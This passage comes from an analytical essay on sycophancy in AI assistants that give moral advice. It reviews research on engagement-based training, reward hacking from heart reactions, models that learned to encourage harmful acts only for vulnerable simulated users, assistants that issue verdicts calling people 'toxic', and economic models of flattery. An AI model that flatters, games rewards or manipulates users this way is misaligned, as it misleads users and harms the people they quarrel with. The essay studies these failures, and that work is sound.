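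A developer could partly address the problem by giving the model paired accounts of one conflict, like those suggested for audits, and penalising it whenever it told both people that they had done nothing wrong. The penalty would not stop the model from siding with the wrong person. Real users also tell only one side, so the penalty would affect their conversations only if what the model learned from paired accounts carried over to single ones.

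### Training on engagement

Companies can also train on what users do, such as replying or coming back, without asking them to compare answers. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from the companion-app company Chai Research. The company's researchers trained reward models on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept talking after a reply. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message and sent the one that scored highest. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The researchers did not check whether the chatbot had become more agreeable.

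*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Meta AI's behaviour changed when its training signal included the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users can attach to its answers. The researchers had found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active about a week later. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the assistant in an A/B test.

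| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also started saying goodbye unprompted, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one exchange it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Developers call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

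Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but some of their findings bear on moral advice. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. A question is one of the gentlest ways to challenge someone, as when the warm reply asks whether the friend knows why the user wasn't at the wedding. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a small and probably unusual set of reactions shaped the assistant for everybody.

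Meta was later more careful with such signals when developing the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Meta released eight of them to the public and tested them, and seven increased engagement, by up to 19% on a measure of how much active users engaged. The researchers considered training directly on predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue talking, but decided these were too easy to exploit. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and the researchers recognised the problem OpenAI had met when it added thumbs data to GPT-4o's training. They used the predictions only to help choose examples for the model to learn from, and relied mainly on trained raters, who judged which replies were more engaging.

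Training too hard for high scores also failed commercially. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred the twelfth version to its predecessor in 71% of comparisons, yet active users engaged with it about 3% less. Meta then decided to keep such win rates below 65%. The drop in engagement gives companies a business reason to limit training on ratings, which fits the view that the market limits flattery. But this restraint applies to excesses that users notice, such as the twelfth version's surge in emojis, and may not apply to a model that calmly takes the user's side.

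Over the same 15 versions, the share of replies that an automatic judge marked as preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%, and the share with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements, which makes sense because most of these characters exist for entertainment. But a developer who trains a model to moralise less needs to check that it still raises moral objections, and the researchers don't report doing so.

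#### Users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. The model had refused to do this before training, but learned to do it within a few rounds. In another setting, it learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

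The researchers then changed the mix of users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. Filtering out bad conversations with another model during training helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

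Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad advice, and gave the vulnerable ones obvious traits such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to treat vulnerable users differently, but not how often this happens. The result matters for moral advice because a model could likewise learn to affirm people only when they ask about relationships, and those conversations are too rare to shift a company's averages much.

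### Written principles instead of ratings

Developers can avoid users' bias by having a model grade answers against written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since the bias they describe comes from human preferences. But the grading model has to turn a principle into specific criteria, and in doing so it can reintroduce the preference for agreement.

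Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views and marked down those that challenged them. The instructions for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

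The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with these instructions, and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. For all 20 values, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average was 39.9% for copies trained to show a value, 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a neutral grader. Supportiveness made the largest difference, at six percentage points. The gap was still growing when training stopped after 1,000 steps.

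These effects are small, and the researchers picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. So written principles don't inevitably lead to flattery, but a company can't assume that they prevent it. A principle such as "be supportive" needs an explanation that a supportive friend sometimes disagrees. The company also has to check the grader's scores, because the grader may interpret the principle differently from the company's staff.

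Changing the source of the ratings would also not affect what happens after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. It rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and profiles were invented, so the increase in real conversations may differ. But an assistant with memory builds this kind of profile automatically.

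## Can reputation discipline flattery when moral advice is hard to check?

Users rate an answer within minutes but judge an assistant over months. If they learn from experience which assistants give good advice, an honest company could accept worse ratings at first and still win more customers eventually, as a good mechanic does. Economists have modelled this kind of reputation for newspapers, repair shops and office subordinates, and most of their models suggest that it would help an honest assistant less than one might hope.

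### Why agreement looks like competence

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) uses a model of news to show that customers can reward slant even if they have no taste for flattery. Someone who is fairly sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will think less of a guidebook that names Sydney. Similarly, a reader who can't tell how good a newspaper is will sensibly trust it more when it reports what they already expected. Newspapers therefore slant reports towards their readers' beliefs to look accurate, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off.

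Suppose the user who skipped a friend's wedding is 80% sure that this was fair. The user also thinks it equally likely that the adviser is good, meaning always correct, or merely answers at random. A good adviser would then have an 80% chance of saying "you were right", and a guesser a 50% chance. After hearing those words, the user should raise the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to

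(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

A good adviser would have only a 20% chance of saying "you were wrong", so that verdict lowers the probability to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

This user takes the criticism seriously and isn't being vain. Hearing "you were wrong" should reduce their confidence that they acted fairly from 80% to 57%, but they would still think that they were probably right and that the adviser was probably guessing.

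Later proof of the truth changes the result completely:

| What the adviser said | Chance the adviser is good, without proof | If the user proves to have been right | If the user proves to have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You were right" | 62% | 67% | 0% |
| "You were wrong" | 29% | 0% | 67% |

With these numbers, an adviser who is certain that the user was wrong earns a better reputation with the user, on average, by being honest if the user learns the truth more than a third of the time. If the adviser is only 75% sure, the user has to learn the truth about half the time.

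Flattery also has a limit in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, because customers take into account that the weaker source chooses what to report. In the wedding example, a guesser who says "you were right" 80% of the time cannot be told apart from a good adviser, so it has no reason to agree more often. If users knew that guessers always agreed, hearing "you were right" would lower the probability that the adviser was good to 44%.

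But that limit depends on how often users expect to be right, and both sides in a quarrel often feel sure of themselves. Suppose the user is right in only five of ten quarrels and never learns the truth about any of them. A perfect adviser would agree five times, just as a guesser would on average. If the user still expected to be right 80% of the time, they would give this perfect adviser a 10% chance of being good. They would give an adviser who agreed eight times an 87% chance. A sensible user might begin to doubt themselves before the tenth quarrel, but without any proof.

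Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant where customers get independent evidence of the truth, and they report empirical evidence that fits this. The model also predicts that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce slant. A rival newspaper can send its own reporter to the scene, but a second assistant asked about a quarrel usually has only the same user's account of it.

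### Moral advice as a credence good

Economists classify products partly by when buyers can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which people inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge once they have drunk it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, which buyers often can't judge even after using it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) explain that the seller of such a good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair, for example, may never find out whether a cheaper one would have worked.

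Competition doesn't necessarily keep such sellers honest. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a market in which customers differ in how patient they are and how hard it is for them to try another supplier. They prove that this market has no equilibrium without fraud. AI users can get a second opinion more easily than drivers can, which should help, but some users, unlike drivers, would rather not have an honest assessment.

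Another mechanic could settle the matter by taking the car apart, but no comparable check can settle whether it was fair to miss a wedding. The friend's reaction may still give the user partial evidence. Suppose friends are twice as likely to be hurt when the user was in the wrong, and this friend is hurt. In the worked example, an adviser who had said "you were wrong" would then have a 40% chance of being good, and one who had said "you were right" would have a 57% chance, so the affirming adviser would still look better. The order would reverse only if hurt were more than four times as likely when the user was wrong, because the user began 80% confident of having been right.

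The advice also affects what evidence the user gets. A user who is challenged may call the friend, whose answer then tests the advice, but one who is told they did nothing wrong has no reason to call. If the truth comes out only after a challenge, it has to come out 87% of the time, rather than a third, before honesty is better for the adviser's reputation. Even then, an apology the user owed can go badly because the friend is still too angry to accept it.

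Later regret is also a poor check on flattery. A user whose assistant sided with them against a friend may not regret the falling-out until years later, when they have forgotten the conversation or blame the friend for never getting in touch. By then the company will have replaced the model several times, so even a user who remembered would be judging a product that no longer exists.

### Customers who want their beliefs confirmed

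Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers want only accurate news. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, ask what happens if readers also enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. They describe a reader's satisfaction as

value of the news − c × (slant)² − f × (report − reader's belief)² − price

where c measures the reader's dislike of slant and f the taste for confirmation. The report that satisfies this reader most is a weighted average of belief and fact:

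report = (f × belief + c × facts) ÷ (f + c)

Suppose a user thinks they bear 20% of the blame for a quarrel, and the facts suggest 60%. If the user gives equal weight to agreement (f) and accuracy (c), the most satisfying answer is 40%. If they give no weight to agreement, the most satisfying answer is 60%, and even a company without competitors would give it.

When all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant their stories the same way a single paper would, and competition only lowers the price. This seems the closest match to personal advice, because many people who ask about a quarrel believe they were mostly in the right, even though their opinions differ on almost everything else. An assistant can also lean towards each user separately, while a newspaper has to pick one slant for all its readers.

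When readers disagree, competition can make newspapers more slanted. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1, as on a political scale. A single newspaper slants towards the middle, but two competing papers slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, positions more extreme than those of any reader. Readers find it harder to switch between papers that are further apart, so both papers can charge more. They move apart until the higher price no longer makes up for the readers they lose. This result assumes that the papers compete on price, so it applies less to ChatGPT, where about eleven in twelve users pay nothing.

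Mullainathan and Shleifer are more hopeful about someone who reads both papers. In their model, newspapers slant by leaving facts out. They imagine two reports on a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", omits the earlier figure, and the other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", omits the current one. Someone who reads both gets all the facts. But if two papers slant the same way, reading both is no better than reading the less slanted one. A user who asks two assistants about a quarrel with a friend is usually in that position, because both lean towards the user, while the friend's assistant leans the other way.

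The model also includes a theory of spin, in which a politician who releases information first can shape the coverage by choosing which facts the papers start from. A user who asks an assistant about a private quarrel has the same power. The assistant leans towards the user's belief, and the user also chooses which facts it is given. Its answer can therefore be slanted even if the assistant adds no slant.

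### Subordinates who agree with the boss

Users who rate moral advice have little to compare it with except their own opinion. Many managers have the same problem when they judge their staff, and Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that this gives workers a reason to conform to their managers' opinions.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model simply. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can investigate, and will estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss can't observe that effort and has only a rough estimate of their own, so they pay the employee more the closer the two estimates are. This encourages hard work, since both estimates tend to be near the truth. But it also encourages the employee to find out what the boss thinks and report something similar.

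Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. An AI company could similarly leave users' ratings out of training when the conversation is about a personal conflict. It would lose any information in those ratings about clarity and kindness, just as Prendergast's firm loses some of its workers' effort.

Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain, whereas a boss in the model should hide them until the employee has reported. Users of assistants are more like the real bosses. A user who asks "Was it fair to stay away, after everything she did?" shows which answer they hope for before the assistant replies.

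The economist Walter Block argues in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) that markets solve this problem, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He thinks the real danger lies in governments, which face no such discipline. His argument is plausible where bad advice costs the firm money, as when a manufacturer's engineers hide a design fault, but an AI company loses no money when a user loses a friend over its advice.

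Advisers can also gain by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the adviser knows how good their information is, they may defy an instruction in order to seem able. An assistant might likewise win a reputation for insight by finding hidden motives in every quarrel. If it sold well, that would show that disagreement sells, but its users would be no better informed about whether they had acted wrongly.

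### Flattery as a way to avoid being checked

The way people check answers can also lead to flattery. Cheng and Reshidi analyse a company that advertises how reliable its assistant is, for instance with mathematics scores, and wants users to think it equally reliable on their own questions, though on some topics it is less so. During training, the company decides how the assistant turns its assessments into answers. The company gains nothing directly when the assistant agrees with users, but it loses users once they become convinced that the assistant is worse than advertised.

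Gentzkow and Shapiro's result reverses in this model because an answer is an estimate, such as the share of the blame that a user bears. The better an adviser's evidence, the further its estimate can move from what the user already thought. An answer far from the user's view is therefore a sign of quality, and a weaker assistant that is meant to look reliable has to exaggerate.

In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical illustration, the advertised assistant gives its evidence a weight of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for what the user already believed. On the user's topic, the real one should give its evidence a weight of only 0.3. Suppose the user expects to bear 20% of the blame and the real assistant's honest estimate is 30%. If users check every answer with the same probability, the company does best with these answers:

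| How often users check | Blame the assistant reports |
|---|---|
| Never | 38% |
| A quarter of the time | 32% |
| Always | 31% |

But people are more likely to check what surprises them. In the illustration, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches the user's belief to about a quarter for a very surprising one. A check tends to hurt the weaker assistant, because its estimates usually miss the truth by more. The company therefore gains by keeping answers close to what users already believe. It does best when the assistant shades about 85% of its answers towards the user's belief and exaggerates only when its estimate is far from that belief.

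With the same two weights, their condition for flattery holds even if users never check unsurprising answers and check surprising ones just over 6% of the time, provided the rate rises steeply. Such selective checking can be reasonable. Someone who takes the assistant's word that they did nothing wrong carries on as before, but someone advised to apologise has more reason to ask around first, because they may feel foolish if the advice is bad.

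Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy. It is less certain that the resulting distortion in moral advice would be flattery. In the model, a check reveals the exact truth, but asking a sister about the wedding does not. And when an assistant knows almost nothing about the topic, the model predicts exaggeration instead, because answers that all stayed close to users' beliefs would reveal how little the assistant knows.

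### Theories in which competition helps users

Some computer scientists reach much more optimistic conclusions. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, study companies that compete to make predictions, and assume that each user picks a company whose prediction is correct for them. If two companies are both correct, half of those users go to each. A company's market share is then

½ × (share of users it gets right + share of users that only it gets right)

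Suppose company A is right for 80% of users and company B is right for 70%, including 15% of all users whom A gets wrong. If the users whom both get right split evenly, A's share is 52.5% and B's is 42.5%, so 95% of users get an accurate answer. Each company has a reason to look for users whom the other fails. In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, a few companies were enough to serve as many users as possible, usually after one round of updates.

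An honest assistant would gain the users whom flattering ones had misled only if those users could recognise an accurate answer. But someone who could recognise an accurate answer about whether they had been fair wouldn't need to ask.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that competition can help even if every company is biased. In its example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies, and each company wants patients to be treated well but also wants to sell its own drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, their biases cancel out, and the average of their interests matches the doctor's.

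Competition must serve the doctor about as well as an unbiased system would. If the doctor would be better off with an unbiased system, any company could win the doctor over by offering one. If none does, each company must be at least as well off as it would be if the doctor used one. The doctor's interests are the average of the companies', so the doctor must be at least as well off too.

The researchers used 1,000 ethical scenarios to test whether biases might cancel in this way. They had a language model judge the scenarios under one prompt, to represent a person's values, and then under up to 100 rephrasings, to represent imperfect AI systems. A weighted mixture of the systems matched the original judgments much better than any single system did. They found the same pattern with real people's answers to opinion polls.

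Companies may all share a bias toward flattery, unlike a drug company's preference for its own drug. If each company wants some mixture of what is good for users and what pleases them, any average of the companies' aims still includes pleasing users. Competition could remove this bias only if some company gained from something else, as one might if both sides of a quarrel paid for its assistant. The theory also assumes that companies care about what users do, but a company that depends on subscriptions may care mainly about whether users renew.

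In a later paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many users and find that it helps if companies can treat each user differently. In one example, two companies serve two users. Each company wants to inform one user but cares more, say twice as much, about keeping the other ignorant. If it has to give both the same answers, it does better to tell them nothing, so neither user learns anything from either company. With personalised assistants, the companies can compete for each user separately, and both users get good information.

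This is a useful reply to people who see personalisation only as a way to lock users in. But in the model, users try the assistants, work out how much each one's advice is worth to them, and choose the best. Many people can do this with recipes or code. A user who judges moral advice by how often it matches an inflated opinion of themselves will choose badly. Conlon and Schwardmann think many users allow for an assistant's bias, which would reduce the error but wouldn't give them the friend's side of the story.

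### When impulses and considered wishes differ

A company might try to avoid these problems by ignoring what users say and watching whether they keep using the product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

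Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, such as a post or a video, the impulsive self may carry on automatically. If it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to stop. The considered self also decides whether to open the product, and they treat its wishes as what the user really wants.

The model is about social media, but it fits a long conversation about a quarrel. Suppose each useful exchange with an assistant is worth 1.5 to the user, every exchange takes time worth 1, and a conversation has five useful exchanges on average. Now suppose the assistant becomes so soothing that each reply has some chance of prompting the user to write again on impulse, even with nothing left to gain.

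| Version of the assistant | Average exchanges | Average net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2.5 |
| More useful: six useful exchanges | 6 | 3.0 |
| More soothing: 50% chance of an impulsive message | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very soothing: 75% chance of an impulsive message | 8 | −0.5 |

An A/B test that measured conversation length could not distinguish the second version from the third, although one makes the user better off and the other worse off. The considered self would expect to be worse off for opening the fourth version and would stop using it. A company that gradually made its assistant more soothing could therefore see conversations get steadily longer until people suddenly quit.

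Retention is a better measure than length in this model, because the considered self decides whether to return. But retention would not reveal the fall from 2.5 to 1.5, since the user still gains something from each visit. People may also return for less considered reasons than the model assumes. Someone who opens an assistant at midnight, furious with a friend, is probably not acting on a considered wish.

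Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount of other evidence to find out which kinds of content people are glad to have used, rather than avoiding everything that appeals to impulse. An AI company could do this by asking users a few weeks after a conversation whether they were glad to have had it.

### When honesty pays

Reputation can reward honesty only if users learn fairly often whether the assistant was right, including when it agreed with them. They also have to connect what they learn with the assistant and choose their next one on that basis, rather than on how they feel in the moment. Coding comes close to meeting these conditions, because programmers usually find out when an assistant has approved a faulty program, and their employer can decide calmly which assistant to pay for next year.

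Most moral advice fails the first of these conditions, at least when someone asks for a verdict on something they have already done. Reputation has better prospects when the advice concerns an ongoing relationship. Someone who asks about the same colleague every week will see whether the advice is making things better, and has reason to care. But they may still credit the assistant for their own good sense, or blame the colleague when the advice fails.

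An assistant can also make part of its advice testable. A user may never be able to check the claim "You were wrong to stay away", but can test the prediction "I think your friend would be glad to hear from you" with one phone call. A company whose assistant often made such predictions, and was usually right, could earn a reputation for understanding people. Users would then have some reason to listen when the assistant told them something they couldn't check. This would work only with users who made the call, and an assistant that tells people they have nothing to apologise for gives them little reason to call.

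Companies sell one assistant for every purpose, so a reputation earned on other tasks can carry over to moral advice. A user who has seen the assistant do their taxes correctly may trust what it says about a wedding, even though the two tasks have little in common. The company could lose that trust if flattery in personal conversations became a public scandal, but agreeing with a user about an old quarrel is unlikely to cause one.

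## What follows for moral reflection with consumer assistants

A user who can't rely on reputation to keep an assistant honest can still choose what to ask it for. Some kinds of help with a moral question are useful even from an assistant that tends to please its user, but others are of little use.

### What a person needs to hear

Someone who wants to know whether they acted well needs to hear the case against their own view. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases an AI tool on three reasons John Stuart Mill gave in *On Liberty* for hearing opposing views. The opposing view may be right. If it is wrong, it may still contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely wrong, answering it helps people understand their own view, which may otherwise become what Mill called "dead dogma".

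Ordinary assistants raise some objections, as they did in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, though most of those tasks were not about moral questions. Users seem to mind objections less when the assistant is warm.

The user also needs to hear the side of people who aren't in the conversation. In a preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues report that the affirming assistant was significantly less likely than the faultfinding one to mention the other person or their perspective. They suggest that this may be why affirmation made people less willing to repair the conflict. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because an assistant that blames someone for hurting a friend almost has to mention the friend. But users' ratings won't correct the omission, because the people left out don't rate the assistant's responses.

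When a user asks for a verdict, the assistant's answer has to depend on the facts. "Yes, that was fair" is informative only if the assistant would have said something else if the user had behaved worse. An assistant that affirms everyone will be right about many of them, but none of them will learn anything from its answer. Approval serves the need for a verdict worst, because "yes" is pleasant to hear whether or not it is true.

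### How much an assistant's agreement tells the user

Suppose 200 people ask an assistant about a quarrel, and 100 of them acted rightly and 100 wrongly. The assistant affirms 90 of those who acted rightly and 51 of those who acted wrongly. The second figure matches the average rate at which models cleared people whom Reddit users had blamed.

Suppose an assistant judges the conduct of 200 people, half of whom acted rightly. It affirms 141, of whom 90 (64%) acted rightly, and disagrees with 59, of whom 10 (17%) did. A user who started with even odds should therefore become only slightly more confident after hearing "you were right", but much less confident after hearing "you were wrong".

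The result depends heavily on which assistant is used. The table keeps the 90% assumption and uses the lowest, average and highest rates from the same test.

| How often the assistant affirms people who acted wrongly | Chance the user was right, after agreement | Chance the user was right, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 83% | 11% |
| 51% | 64% | 17% |
| 79% | 53% | 32% |

Agreement from the most affirming model is almost worthless. Users seldom know which row describes their own assistant.

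A user who is 80% sure of having been fair should become 88% sure if the average assistant agrees and 45% sure if it disagrees. Criticism from an adviser who rarely criticises deserves attention, as it would from a loyal friend, even though the user may be tempted to dismiss it as a sign that the assistant is no good.

These figures are too favourable to the assistant, because the posters' own accounts were enough for Reddit users to blame them. Other people leave out the worst part of what they did, sometimes without noticing. An assistant would presumably treat their accounts like those of people who acted rightly, and affirm 90% of them.

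If half of those who acted wrongly tell a story that makes them look right, the assistant's agreement raises the chance that a user was right from 50% to only 56%, and its disagreement lowers it to 25%. Some people also make themselves look worse than they were. If a fifth of those who acted rightly do so, and the assistant affirms only 51% of that fifth, the figures become 54% and 38%. Both answers are then weak evidence of what happened. Better training can't fully solve this, because an assistant can't weigh facts that nobody has told it. But it can ask for them, with a question such as "What would your friend say happened?"

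The number of reasons an assistant gives for agreeing with a user is weak evidence that the user is right, since the assistant may have selected them to fit the user's view. In Batista and Griffiths' mathematical model, an assistant picks examples that fit what the user already thinks, but the user takes them for a fair sample. On average, such users get no closer to the truth, yet each becomes surer of their first guess. This happens even to a perfectly rational user who has no wish to be flattered. In Batista and Griffiths' number-sequence experiment, unmodified GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence about as much as a version told to confirm their guesses. Likewise, an assistant's four good reasons for having stayed away from a wedding are weak support for that choice if it could as easily have found four for going.

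A user can test a verdict by starting a new conversation, with memory switched off, and changing a fact that ought to matter. For example, if a friend spread a lie that made the user lose a job, the user could leave out the lie. If the assistant still says that staying away from the friend was fair, its first verdict didn't depend on the lie.

Few people will bother to test an answer they like, and Cheng and Reshidi show that this habit can make flattery profitable. One careful user won't change how a company trains its model, but can avoid being misled by the model.

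### Leaving the judgment to the assistant

Even an assistant that never flattered anyone could be bad for moral reflection if people let it do their thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 on several scales from "none" to "severe". On a test set, its ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

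One scale concerned "value judgment distortion", in which a person's judgments of right and wrong move away from their own values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they measured only the potential for distortion, meaning how far the user left moral judgments to Claude. The examples below come from the instructions they gave the rating model, and the frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

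| Level | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant calls it "disrespectful and immature" | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | A user asks again and again about a row over a sister's wedding: were they wrong, were they selfish, should they feel guilty? | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | A user seeks verdicts on divorce, parenting, work, politics and money, and trusts the assistant's judgment above their own | 1 in 2,100 |

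Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million chatbot conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure, there would be about 48,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions was much more common in personal conversations, appearing in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle.

The moral verdicts were most often about other people in the user's life. Users asked "am I wrong" or "is this manipulation", and Claude called their partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and told them to leave. It called colleagues "vultures" and "cowards", and told users they owed their relatives nothing. In conversations about affairs, it described the betrayed spouse as "emotionally dead" without considering the spouse's perspective. Users rarely objected. These phrases come from summaries that a model wrote to protect users'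 privacy, and the researchers warn that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

Claude also diagnosed people's spouses from one-sided accounts. When users added context or expressed mixed feelings, it typically took this as evidence that they were playing down abuse. Some of these spouses probably were abusive, but Claude was explaining away the only evidence in their favour that it was likely to get.

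### What users' ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues also analysed about 560,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions.

Users who showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own gave ratings well below average, and often expressed regret. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they never discovered the mistake.

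The low ratings suggest that approval can correct some harm, but only when users recognise it and return to the same conversation to say so. People who come to see a friend as toxic, for example, may go on believing it. The evidence is much weaker for moral judgments than for messages. The researchers found no case of a user adopting a distorted moral judgment among the 1.5 million conversations, and they had no confirmed example to test their detection method on.

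Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the researchers don't claim that users gave a thumbs-up because Claude had judged for them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that left the decision to them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Distortion potential became more common in the rated conversations from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the increase to those models, because the users, their topics and their willingness to confide may also have changed.

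The researchers tested whether training would reward an assistant for taking over, using 360 invented conversations selected to prompt that behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set barely changed how often the chosen answer took over. This preference model therefore didn't strongly reward the behaviour, but it didn't discourage it either.

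In one published example, a user has drafted a message to a roommate about late payments and is now thinking of letting the matter go. The preference model gave a score of 1.03 to an answer that argued against waiting and ended by telling the user to send the message, and 0.63 to one that argued similarly but then asked what the user was afraid the roommate might say. The higher-scoring answer also said that if the roommate got defensive, "That tells you something important about them, not about you." The researchers chose the example to show the preference model favouring such an answer, so it isn't typical.

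Approval can therefore reward an assistant for two different failures, agreeing with users and deciding for them. "Yes, that was fair" agrees with the user who skipped the wedding. "You owe your friend an apology. Send this tonight" decides for the user without agreeing. "She's toxic, block her" probably does both. *Who's in Charge?* measures mainly the second failure, because its instructions exclude cases where the assistant only validates a judgment the user has already made. It would probably rate the blunt reply to the wedding question as mildly distorting, but might not count an affirming reply at all.

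An assistant can fail by agreeing too readily or by making moral decisions for people, and a company that corrects one failure can make the other worse. An assistant trained to challenge people may start issuing verdicts, while training it never to decide may lead it to fall back on "only you can know", which someone hoping to be let off will hear as permission. Anthropic accordingly calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient".

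The researchers' ideal, an assistant that helps people discover and follow their own values, can also overlook harm to others. Someone who cares little about old friendships could skip an old friend's wedding, feel fine and be entirely true to their values. The friend would still be hurt, and anyone helping the user think about right and wrong should bring that up.

Companies can try to reduce sycophancy without relying on users' ratings. Anthropic studied how people pushed back when asking about relationships and created synthetic conversations with the same patterns. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test that began with conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic can't say how much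 of the improvement came from the new training.

In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Its answer was based on the evidence and gave the person something to think about.

### Which uses survive the incentive problem

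Philosophers were designing AI moral advisers years before ChatGPT existed. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and favours nobody. Their adviser would also be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would apply the user's own principles instead of a single morality for everyone. They argue that this would strengthen people's moral autonomy.

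A commercial assistant can't easily be disinterested when its maker gains from pleasing the user. Even an assistant that reasons from the user's own principles can easily flatter them. If the user says they value self-respect, the assistant can tell them that skipping a wedding was an act of self-respect. *AI and My Values* (2026) warns that an AI system can "perfectly mirror your values while still acting against your interests". People in that study could read an AI's explanation of its reasoning but still couldn't tell whose interests it served.

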